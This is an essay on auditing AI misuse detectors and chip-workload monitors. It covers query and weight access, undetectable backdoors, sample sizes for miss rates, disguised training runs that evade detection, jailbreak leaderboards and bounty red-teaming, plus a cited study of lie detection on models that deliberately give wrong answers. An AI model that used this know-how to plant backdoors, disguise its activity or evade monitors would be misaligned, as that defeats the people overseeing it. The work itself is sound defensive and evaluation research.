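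Queries are more useful for auditing a detector than a chatbot because a detector has a narrower task. It returns a score, and the claim already defines what counts as a miss, whereas a chatbot can do harm in many ways and somebody has to judge each of its answers. The operator can also let auditors query the detector separately from the model it guards, which addresses one of Casper and colleagues' objections. Standard tests are especially valuable because companies such as OpenAI retrain their activation classifiers for each new model. An auditor could reuse the same mock requests each time but might have to redo an analysis of the weights from scratch.

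The objection about untried inputs still fully applies, because a blind spot could lie among them. Cen and Alur's argument that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice also fails if a dishonest operator runs the queries. They name manipulation as a topic for future work, and the experiment with substituted responses, which Cen helped conduct two years later, shows how serious it can be.

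That later work also suggests that the value of access depends on the question. In another of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the auditing program had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. When the program was reasonably large, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A miss rate on an agreed set of requests is also calculated by averaging outputs, so an auditor who wants to measure one should probably ask for more queries before asking for weights.

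Finding unknown failures is a different task, and the results for internal access are mixed. Goyal and colleagues trained programs to judge whether replies from four large language models were lies. The score was again the chance that a program would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. With 3,000 examples and no access to hidden layers, the programs averaged 90%. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 92% using only 100 examples and 98% using 3,000. Each further layer added a percentage point or less.

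But these figures are for the kind of lie the programs were trained on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 99% on familiar lies and 67% on unfamiliar ones. On one unfamiliar kind, in which a model deliberately chooses a wrong answer, the programs did no better than chance at spotting lies from two of the models. More training examples usually made the results on unfamiliar kinds slightly worse.

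An auditor who learns to recognise a detector's known failures from its activations could have the same trouble with unknown ones. That would be a serious limitation, because auditors want activations in large part to find unknown failures. The evidence is only suggestive, since it concerns lies in chatbot replies rather than misses by a misuse detector, and Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might do better with the same access. They didn't test using gradients to search for failures, so the evidence doesn't count against that approach.

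To address who should have to justify access, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption. If the operator claims a miss rate of at most 5%, the auditor can presume either that the detector meets that limit or that it doesn't, until the evidence shows otherwise.

If the auditor runs 20 independent tests and the detector misses none, an auditor who presumes compliance would pass the operator. But a detector with a miss rate just over 5% would have about a 36% chance of passing all 20 tests, so an auditor who presumes non-compliance would ask for more evidence. An operator presumed compliant benefits from giving the auditor as little as possible, while one presumed non-compliant has a reason to offer more queries, logs or even weights. An auditor with no legal power to demand access can still presume non-compliance and decline to endorse the claim.

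### Would reading the weights settle the matter?

Even an auditor who can read the weights may be unable to predict what the detector will do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also proved that a dishonest trainer can give certain classifiers a hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

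This theorem assumes that whoever trained the classifier tampered with it on purpose, so it doesn't cover blind spots that arise by accident. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The guarantee against auditors who have the weights covers only two training methods, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that both are limited to networks with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a result that covers any classifier, but it assumes the auditor can only send queries.

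Bogdanov and colleagues extend the limit to deeper networks, provided that the first layer is random and remains untrained, the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences beyond set bounds, and the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. Honest and tampered versions of such networks are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

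The misuse detectors described so far don't clearly meet these conditions. The probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use activations from a trained language model, and Rahman and Tajdari's chip detector is a set of decision trees. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an extension to language models but consider it far from practical. An operator therefore can't cite the theorem to show that inspecting its detector would be pointless, although this doesn't prove that inspection would find a backdoor.

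In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) identifies a large class of backdoors outside the limit. Suppose a saboteur can influence a detector only through the labels on some of its training examples. The sabotage is useful only if the detector learns a rule from these examples that also works on new inputs. An auditor with as many labelled examples of the rule could then run the same training and learn it too.

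Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the sabotaged models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained on the auditor's side reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was very hard to learn, both groups of models scored about 50%, which is chance.

However, the auditor needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and having the weights doesn't automatically provide them. An existing search method found good enough examples for simpler rules, but most attempts failed for the most complicated rule Kaneko tried. The result also does not cover saboteurs who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness in training. It therefore offers more reassurance about an outside company that supplies labelled data than about an operator that trains its own detector and could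 tamper with any part of the process.

Auditors who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider checking that the trainer carried out the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. This would make training much more expensive, and it works best when the trainer only supplies computing power for a standard method. Training the finished classifier a little further might also disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive this.

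Their other proposal is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, which can disable a backdoor that relies on small, precise changes. The defender has to know roughly how large those changes can be. A dishonest trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it, and too much noise would make the classifier useless. Kaneko also cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them, and sees this approach as the natural response when auditors can't get representative examples. Any treatment that alters the detector or its inputs can change its miss and false-alarm rates, so the auditor would have to test the treated version, and the operator would have to use that version.

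### What courts ordered for DNA software

US courts have faced a similar dispute over programs that analyse DNA. Corey Pickett was on trial for murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Traditional methods couldn't handle the small or mixed DNA samples from the guns, so prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics. It calculates how strongly a sample points to the suspect compared with an unrelated person. The defence asked for its source code, but the trial judge refused. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* notes that courts in other states had also protected the code as a trade secret.

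In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It held that defendants who show a particular need can get the source code, along with records of testing, design, bugs, changes and program requirements, under an order that protects the company's secrets. In assessing that need, judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company, and any other relevant facts. An auditor's request for access to a detector could follow the same outline.

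The two sides had also disputed the terms of inspection. Cybergenetics first offered to let an expert view the code on the company's computer under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes and an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that these terms would not let him run the code. Cybergenetics' co-founder, Mark Perlin, said that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. Perlin gave this as a reason not to disclose the code, but it also supports Adams's objection, because a reviewer who can run a program doesn't have to find every error by reading.

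The court had evidence that source-code review finds problems. In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its code, and reviewers found significant errors. A federal judge later unsealed the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. According to a brief from the advocacy group Upturn, Adams found that the code didn't implement the methods used in the program's validation studies. Even flawless studies of those methods would have provided little evidence about the program in use.

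The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. That example is less certain, because STRmix (2021) responded that the briefs in the case contained some incorrect statements about its software.

New Jersey's Attorney General argued that the defence didn't need the code, because expert testimony, published validation studies and decisions by other courts had already established that TrueAllele was reliable. Perlin cited more than thirty validation studies and publications. The court observed that he hadn't mentioned his own or his employees' part in them, and Upturn pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than any in the studies. Within two weeks of the ruling, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information.

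The court drew on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. PCAST recommended black-box studies for methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, such as fingerprint comparison. In these studies, many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors without needing to know how the examiners reach their conclusions. For DNA software, PCAST wanted independent evaluators to establish whether the method is valid and whether the program carries it out correctly. Prosecutors who challenged the Pickett ruling argued that scientists had rejected PCAST's report, and that the court had used it to disregard a large body of validation studies.

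PCAST's two approaches are useful for different parts of a misuse detector. The software around the detector resembles TrueAllele, because people decided what it should do and a reviewer can look for places where the code does something else. The weights are more like a fingerprint examiner's judgement. Nobody wrote the rules they contain, so there is no specification to check them against, and a black-box study is the more promising way to validate them. The study's error rates would apply only to the kinds of cases it tested, and people trying to evade the detector can choose other kinds.

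## Measuring missed cases and false alarms

A black-box study of a detector needs two sets of cases: mock misuse to measure the miss rate, and harmless activity to measure the false-alarm rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which derives guarantees for language models that judge whether a request is an attack, keeps the two sets separate. Its guarantees also require testers to draw the cases in each set independently from a fixed distribution, meaning that the possible cases and the chance of picking each one stay the same throughout. Much of the work of designing a test is choosing that distribution.

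### Writing and labelling the cases

The operator shouldn't write the mock misuse, because the operator knows what its detector catches. The auditor could instead hire specialists in the forbidden activity, such as virologists for a claim about biological weapons. Specialists tend to phrase requests as experts would, so the auditor also needs people who can write the same requests as a beginner would, or in other languages.

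Before anyone writes test cases, the auditor should list the kinds of misuse that the claim covers and decide what share of the test each will make up. These shares can change the result a lot. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe did much worse on jailbreaks and very long prompts than on short attacks. It would miss about 21% of a test with 90% short attacks and 5% each of the other two kinds, but 61% of a test with equal shares of all three. Nobody knows the shares in real misuse, so the auditor should report a rate for each kind as well as the total.

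Each test case also has to match the unit in the claim. The chatbot company's claim was about customers who send at least 100 forbidden requests, so one test case is a whole mock customer rather than one request.

An operator that has seen the test cases can train its detector on them. The auditor should keep them secret until the operator has finalized the detector and its threshold, then run them on a copy of the detector that the operator can't watch. If the cases have to pass through the operator's computers, the auditor can use each one only once, so it helps to write several times as many as one test needs and pick from them at random. The auditor can also give the operator a digital fingerprint of the cases and labels before the test, to prove later that nobody altered them after seeing the results.

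At least two experts should label each case under the claim's definition of misuse, without seeing each other's labels or the detector's scores. A third expert can settle disagreements, but some cases may remain in dispute. Suppose that in a test of 299 cases, the detector's only misses are four requests that the experts can't agree on. Dropping those four would support a miss rate below about 1%, while counting them as misuse would raise that limit to about 3%. Dropping them probably makes the detector look better than it is, since requests that divide experts are likely to be hard for it too. The auditor should choose a rule for disputed cases in advance and report both figures. If the experts disagree about a large share of the cases, the claim's definition needs rewriting before anyone runs a test.

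The harmless set should include requests that resemble misuse. A detector that flagged every mention of anthrax would catch all the mock misuse involving anthrax. The test would reveal the flaw only if it included harmless requests that also mention anthrax, such as a farmer's question about vaccinating cattle. The nuclear detector built by Anthropic and the NNSA raised false alarms on conversations about Middle East news, so its test may have lacked harmless conversations of that kind.

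Harmless activity that resembles misuse may be rare in real traffic, so the false-alarm rate on it doesn't predict how many flags reviewers will receive. To estimate that number, the auditor needs a separate sample of ordinary activity. The auditor should also measure misses and false alarms at the same threshold. Otherwise the operator could quote the miss rate from a low threshold and the false-alarm rate from a high one.

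### How many cases a claim needs

If a detector misses a share p of the cases in the distribution, its chance of catching all n cases in a test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the operator claims a miss rate below 1%, and the auditor wants 95% confidence in the classical sense. The test must then be long enough that a detector with a miss rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

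The auditor therefore needs 299 cases with no misses. The same calculation for a miss rate below 0.1% gives 2,995.

Other fields use the same arithmetic. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) lists 299 as the sample size for a 99% limit at 95% confidence. The documentation for `reliability`, a software library for engineers, gives 2,995 as the number of items that must survive a test to show 99.9% reliability. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit on a side effect's rate at about 3/n if none of n patients suffers it.

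If the detector misses one case, the auditor has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The table gives the number of cases needed for other limits and other numbers of misses.

| Misses in the test | To support a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
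| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The auditor has to choose the number of permitted misses before the test. An auditor who plans 299 cases, sees one miss and then adds 174 more gives the detector a second chance to pass. Under that rule, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence would be about 92%.

A good detector can also fail a test that requires a perfect score. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%, and the chance of passing rises to 92% if the auditor runs 473 cases and permits one miss. The operator should therefore claim a limit well above the miss rate it expects, or be prepared to pay for a larger test.

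The test needs more cases if the operator tries several versions of the detector on the same cases and keeps the best, because each version has its own chance of passing by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* uses a union bound, which adds up those chances. With ten versions, each can have at most a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly if the total is to stay within 5%, so a version with a perfect score must be tested on 528 cases instead of 299.

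The same formulas apply to false alarms, but the limits usually have to be lower because almost all traffic is harmless. An auditor needs 29,956 harmless cases without a false alarm to support a rate below 0.01%. If the nuclear detector's record of no false alarms covered about 80 harmless prompts, it supports only a rate below 3.7%.

### Misuse that nobody put in the test

These limits hold only for misuse drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose five virologists write 299 requests in English and the detector catches them all. If a customer then uses a shorthand that none of the five thought of, the detector could miss every one of that customer's requests, even though the limit was calculated correctly. Testing another 3,000 requests from the same five people would tighten the limit, but it still wouldn't apply to the shorthand.

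A test on a mixture of misuse also supports a much weaker claim about each kind than about the mixture as a whole. If 299 cases cover ten kinds equally, each kind has only about 30. A perfect score then supports a miss rate below 1% for the mixture, but only below about 10% for any one kind. An evader can choose the kind that the detector handles worst, so the auditor may need 299 cases of every kind, or nearly 3,000 in all.

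In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps between the cases that a classifier gets right. They trained three toxic-text classifiers, all of which appeared to do well on ordinary measures. They then drew box-shaped regions around the internal numbers that each classifier produced for known harmful prompts, and checked mathematically whether the classifier would flag every point inside. In every set of boxes they tried, some points would have passed as harmless. These points may not correspond to any text a person could type, so the result doesn't prove that real toxic messages would get through. But it is a reason not to assume that a classifier will flag everything between the harmful examples it flags.

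### The chip detector's test results

Chip detectors are easier to test in one respect, because a tester who starts a job knows whether it is training and doesn't need experts to label it. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centres, totalling about 117 chip-hours. They trained AI models in 867 runs and used finished ones in 352. The other 185 runs covered idle chips and work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

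The number of distinct workloads is less certain. Rahman and Tajdari first list 152, with 93 for training, 40 for using finished models and 19 for everything else. A later table has 16 in the last group, for a total of 149, and their description of the data collection gives 162. The numbers of runs add up, and the main error rates don't depend on the workload count. But an auditor who wanted to treat each workload as one test case would have to ask which total is right.

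The classifier's 400 decision trees use 166 summary figures for each window of readings, such as averages, spreads and signs of repetition. In the main test, each window lasted 30 seconds. The researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested every group. They kept all windows from a run in the same group so that the classifier was never tested on a run it had partly trained on. Its accuracy was 98.2%. It missed 1.1% of the training it was meant to detect and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

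These figures describe work similar to what the classifier had seen, including familiar disguises. To estimate how the classifier would handle new disguises, the researchers sorted the existing ones into 20 families, left one family at a time out of the training data, and tested the classifier on that family. They had developed the disguises in five rounds and retrained the classifier after each. In the fifth round, the side trying to evade detection could examine the classifier from the fourth round. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected.

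| Round | Classifier trained on no disguises | Classifier trained on other families only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knew the earlier classifier | Not measured | 43–87% |

After training on examples of a family of disguises, the classifier detected that family 100% of the time in every round. On families left out of training, average detection was 95.2% without the fifth round and 92.2% with it, and five of the 20 families fell below 90%. A test using only disguises the detector's builders already knew would therefore have produced perfect scores and hidden these differences.

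Even the results for families left out of training may be too favourable. The fifth round had two families, and when the researchers left out one, the classifier could still train on the other. The fourth-round classifier had trained on neither, and evaders escaped it up to 94% of the time. The researchers also added new summary figures to the classifier after seeing which disguises defeated it, so its design still reflects what they learned from a family even when that family's examples are removed from the training data.

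### Counting windows, runs or families

The 98.2% accuracy comes from 26,496 windows, but the effective sample is smaller because the windows are not independent. They come from only 1,396 runs, and each 30-second window starts 15 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows share half their readings.

The results suggest that the windows are far from independent. Rahman and Tajdari report an accuracy of 98.21% ± 0.84 percentage points. If the 0.84 is the standard deviation across the five groups, it is about 4.6 times what independent windows would produce. The windows would then be equivalent to roughly 1,250 independent cases, which is close to the number of runs. Five groups are too few for a precise estimate, but 26,496 clearly overstates the effective sample size.

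For an inspector worried about a disguise that nobody has seen before, the sample is only 20 families. Suppose the classifier had caught all 20 when they were left out of its training. With 95% confidence, the share of new families that it would miss could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

In the actual results, the classifier missed five of the 20 families if the inspector counts a family as caught only when the classifier detects at least 90% of it. This raises the upper limit to 46%.

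Both limits assume the 20 families are a random sample of the disguises evaders would use, but the researchers invented these families, often to exploit weaknesses in the classifier they had at the time. They acknowledge that real evaders might try a much wider range. The true share of new families that would escape could therefore be higher or lower than either limit.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a detector that reads a chip's power supply through a probe owned by the auditor. The study recorded 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and 680 traces of disguised training. All the traces came from a single H200. On AI models absent from its training data, the detector was 97% accurate at distinguishing between training, the use of finished models and other computing.

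For the disguised training, they calculated uncertainty across the 17 models instead of treating each trace as a separate case. When the detector had trained on the disguises but not on the AI model, the 95% interval for its detection rate on the hardest of the four disguises was 86% to 100%. When it had trained on the model but not on that disguise, the interval was 48% to 88%. So, at least for the hardest disguise, detection fell more when the disguise was unfamiliar than when the AI model was. Detection of the other three disguises stayed at 99% or above in both tests.

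An additional rule raised the 48–88% to 98–100%, but the researchers designed it to improve detection of this same disguise, so the higher figure isn't a fair estimate for an unfamiliar one. With only four disguises, the upper limit on the share of new ones that escape would be 53% even if the detector caught all four. Gargiulo and Kulp also give 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average for disguises left out of training, but that number is the accuracy on the whole collection. The correct averages are 95.2% and 92.2%.

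### From a 3% error rate to 880,000 flags a day

Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% is probably a rate per 30-second window, though their paper isn't entirely clear. They introduce it as a result for runs left out of training, but a footnote in the same paragraph describes a test on 30-second windows.

On that reading, the detector would raise about 880,000 false flags a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips, none of which is training a model. Each chip produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day, or 28.8 million in total. If a new window started every 15 seconds, as in the study, there would be about twice as many false flags. If the rate is instead per run, and each chip does one job a day, there would be only 306. The auditor should find out whether the rate is per window or per run before using it.

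Nobody could investigate 880,000 flags a day, so the detector has to combine them over time. A large training run takes days or weeks, which leaves time to wait for repeated flags. If false alarms were independent, about 800 sequences of three consecutive false alarms would begin each day, and fewer than one sequence of five.

But errors on the same job probably aren't independent. If a harmless job resembles training, the detector may flag it for as long as it runs. In the extreme case, 3.06% of jobs would cause all the false flags, and 306 of the 10,000 chips would be falsely flagged all day. Requiring more flags in a row wouldn't clear them. The published rate is consistent with both this extreme case and randomly scattered errors, so the auditor needs a false-alarm rate for whole jobs or whole days, measured with the same rule for combining flags that the inspector will use.

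Another experiment by Rahman and Tajdari suggests where persistent false alarms could come from. They ran 286 configurations of harmless work on one model of chip and measured how much calculation each did per unit of data moved. On this measure, 101 fell within the range for training. The classifier also uses changes over time, so 101 out of 286 is not its false-alarm rate. But an auditor should include look-alikes such as these 101 in a test.

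The harmless work in the study also left out some tasks that are common in real data centres, such as serving many users at once and processing large datasets, so the classifier's false-alarm rate on those is unknown. The proportions of training and harmless work also differed from those in a real data centre. In the study, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training were training, but so were most of the runs. If training made up 1% of the windows and the error rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of the windows labelled as training would be training.

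### Labelled data from the inspected site

Scher and Thiergart propose collecting labelled data at the site where the detector will be used. The operator would run its most common permitted workloads while inspectors, with temporary access to the code, confirmed what was running and recorded power use, network traffic and similar readings. The inspectors would then train a classifier on these records. After that, they would need only the readings. They would ask to see the code again if the activity stopped matching the records or the operator changed its workloads substantially.

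A classifier built elsewhere may have to handle chips, software and AI models that are new to it, and Scher and Thiergart also expect a state to be able to fool it at an acceptable cost. Data collected on site would cover the unfamiliar equipment and make evasion harder, because the state would have to closely imitate one of a small number of approved workloads. Inspectors wouldn't necessarily have to see sensitive material during the visit, because the operator could use harmless inputs. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sport to produce nearly the same readings as one answering questions about cybersecurity.

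Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that new chips alone may not require such a visit. When they trained their classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate every time. Classifiers trained on a single model were much less reliable, and those trained on a consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Site data would probably help most with software and workloads the builders had never seen, where it could prevent false alarms on the site's ordinary work.

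Scher and Thiergart's classifier would look for a match with approved activity, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's looks for signs of training. Much of the benefit against disguises would come from this difference, because even a workload that hid those signs and was unrecognisable would cause an alert. A harmless software update might cause one too, and the inspectors would then have to return. Scher and Thiergart don't know how much the readings for one workload vary, or how narrowly to define a workload. They think the method could be ready in less than two years, but the experiments they cite didn't involve anyone trying to deceive the classifier.

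The inspectors would also have to test the classifier on data that they hadn't used to train it. A week's visit could produce millions of windows but cover only a few workloads, so they should set aside the records of entire visits for the test. The inspectors, not the operator, should choose which of the site's regular jobs to label, since an operator could leave out jobs that are hard to classify. The test would give them a false-alarm rate for the site but no miss rate, because a site that follows the rules has no violations to record. To measure misses, the inspectors would have to arrange mock violations on the site's own chips, including disguises that the classifier's builders had never seen.

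## Testing the detector against people who try to avoid it

A person can reword a blocked request and try again, while the cases in a fixed test set don't change when the detector catches them. Anyone who keeps rewording for long enough will end up using requests the detector misses, even if those were rare in the test, so limits calculated from the test don't apply to that person.

Even when testers write all the attacks in advance, the success rate against the same chatbot depends on who chooses them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four companies' chatbots in July 2026. The researchers built jailbreaks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical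 weapons or hacking. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of 500 that experts put together. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% of 1,000 and 77% of 500.

The same attacks produced no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 1,000 random combinations are a fair sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. But an attacker needs only one, and the components can form more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% could still mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

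An adversarial test, also called red-teaming, pays people to get forbidden material past the detector by any means. It measures how much effort this takes, for example 100 hours of work by skilled testers before anyone succeeded. An auditor can't calculate a miss rate from this, because the testers' attempts aren't a random sample of real misuse. The hours also mean little unless the auditor knows how skilled the testers were, what they earned for succeeding, how much of the detector they could see, and what counted as success.

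### The AI Security Institute's five steps

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives developers a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards. Misuse detectors are one example of a safeguard, which can be any technical measure that keeps users from getting harmful help.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. If its usage policy forbids cyber-attacks, for example, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. AISI also finds it valuable for the developer to say which attackers it has in mind. This matters to an auditor because a detector that holds off a beginner for 100 hours might delay an intelligence service for only a few hours.

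The second step is to list the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, others keep users from reaching the model, and a third group keeps the rest effective over time. An auditor relying on one detector needs this list to work out which safeguard stopped each attack.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence. This can come from red-teaming, fixed test sets or automated attacks, and it can cover all the safeguards together or one component at a time. AISI considers third parties important here, either to produce the evidence or to assess the developer's evidence. The fourth step is a plan for repeating the assessment, since people keep inventing jailbreaks. Finally, the developer combines everything into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. AISI sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification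 and in publishing a redacted version.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know whether 100 hours of failed attacks is enough or whether it takes 1,000. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduced a method for estimating risk from testers' effort and presented it as one possible approach.

### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

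The method comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, an imaginary company wants to show that its chatbot adds less than an agreed amount of risk. The company is worried about novices who work alone, have less than $30,000, and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

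Experts first write a set of requests that someone trying to misuse the chatbot would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers from the guarded chatbot, and the company grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the chatbot would be without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester showing how many requests they had completed after a given time. The company doesn't ban the testers' accounts, because bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it adds the delay each ban would have caused, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the company's identity checks.

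The next step converts the testers' time into a delay for the attacker:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a person would make per day if the chatbot answered everything, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The function p gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given time. In words, a person with the guarded chatbot can reach the same chance of success as a person with the unguarded one, but needs E(r) longer.

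The company then calculates the risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. It does this once for the guarded chatbot and once for a world without the chatbot. The difference is the risk that the chatbot adds.

In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt, and anyone who persists to the end has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 30 days with the unguarded chatbot, and testers' results suggest that evading the safeguards adds another 90 days.

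| | Days needed | Share who would persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Unguarded chatbot | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Guarded chatbot | 120 | 5% | 0.05 |

The chatbot adds 0.38 successes a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them.

The weakest number in this calculation is the estimate that only 5% of people would persist for 120 days, because it comes from asking experts and red-teaming can't check it. The testers measured the 90 days of delay. Changing the number of attempts or the damage per success would change every row in the same proportion, so neither affects how much the safeguards help. But if 20% of people would persist, the guarded chatbot would add 0.18 successes a year, six times as many, with the same detector and the same test results.

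The formula also treats delay as the only effect of the safeguards, which is why the safety case has to be about novices. A state with salaried engineers would be almost as likely to keep trying for 120 days as for 30, so a 90-day delay would barely reduce the risk it poses. An auditor therefore can't reuse this argument for a treaty, where the evader is a state.

Another assumption is that each attempt is independent. If one person finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the delay for everyone else can fall from 90 days to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues respond by having the company continue red-teaming after release. Testers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could, and the company promises to fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one of their simulations, risk exceeds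 the limit three months after the safeguards fail completely, so a month is fast enough, but only because the simulated harm takes a long time to prepare. They leave faster threats as an open problem.

They also acknowledge that their model is a toy with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, though a company could choose cautious values for the parameters. The safety case still gives an auditor specific claims to dispute. Some are easy to check, such as whether the testers were hired for their skill, earned more when they succeeded, and owned no shares in the company. Without a model like this, the auditor would have to decide by intuition whether 90 days is a long time.

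### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Anthropic has published two large adversarial tests of its detectors. The first, from January 2025, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a result depends on the version tested. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to scan users' inputs and another to scan the model's outputs, using examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

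The researchers invited 405 people to attack the system and estimate that 183 actively participated. Participants had to use a single jailbreaking strategy to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate from usage logs and a survey that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

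An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for detail as the model's typical answer without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the model gave without safeguards, no report passed on more than five questions.

However, this version refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could hardly have offered it to customers. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts that differed from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. But people had spent the 4,720 hours attacking a different, much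 stricter detector, so an auditor would be wrong to cite those hours and the low refusal rate as evidence about the same system.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people attacking a practical version of the older design found four jailbreaks that answered all eight test questions in half as much detail as the unguarded model. By their own account, this took them 27 hours on average. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* attributes part of the weakness to the old system judging inputs and outputs separately, since some jailbreaks worked by linking the two.

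The researchers tested three newer systems, all of which assess the output together with the input. They classed a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail. The table shows computing power relative to the older design.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
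| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The maximum bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. For the last system, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of effort, but they don't give the number of participants. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find and didn't let participants get answers to all eight questions.

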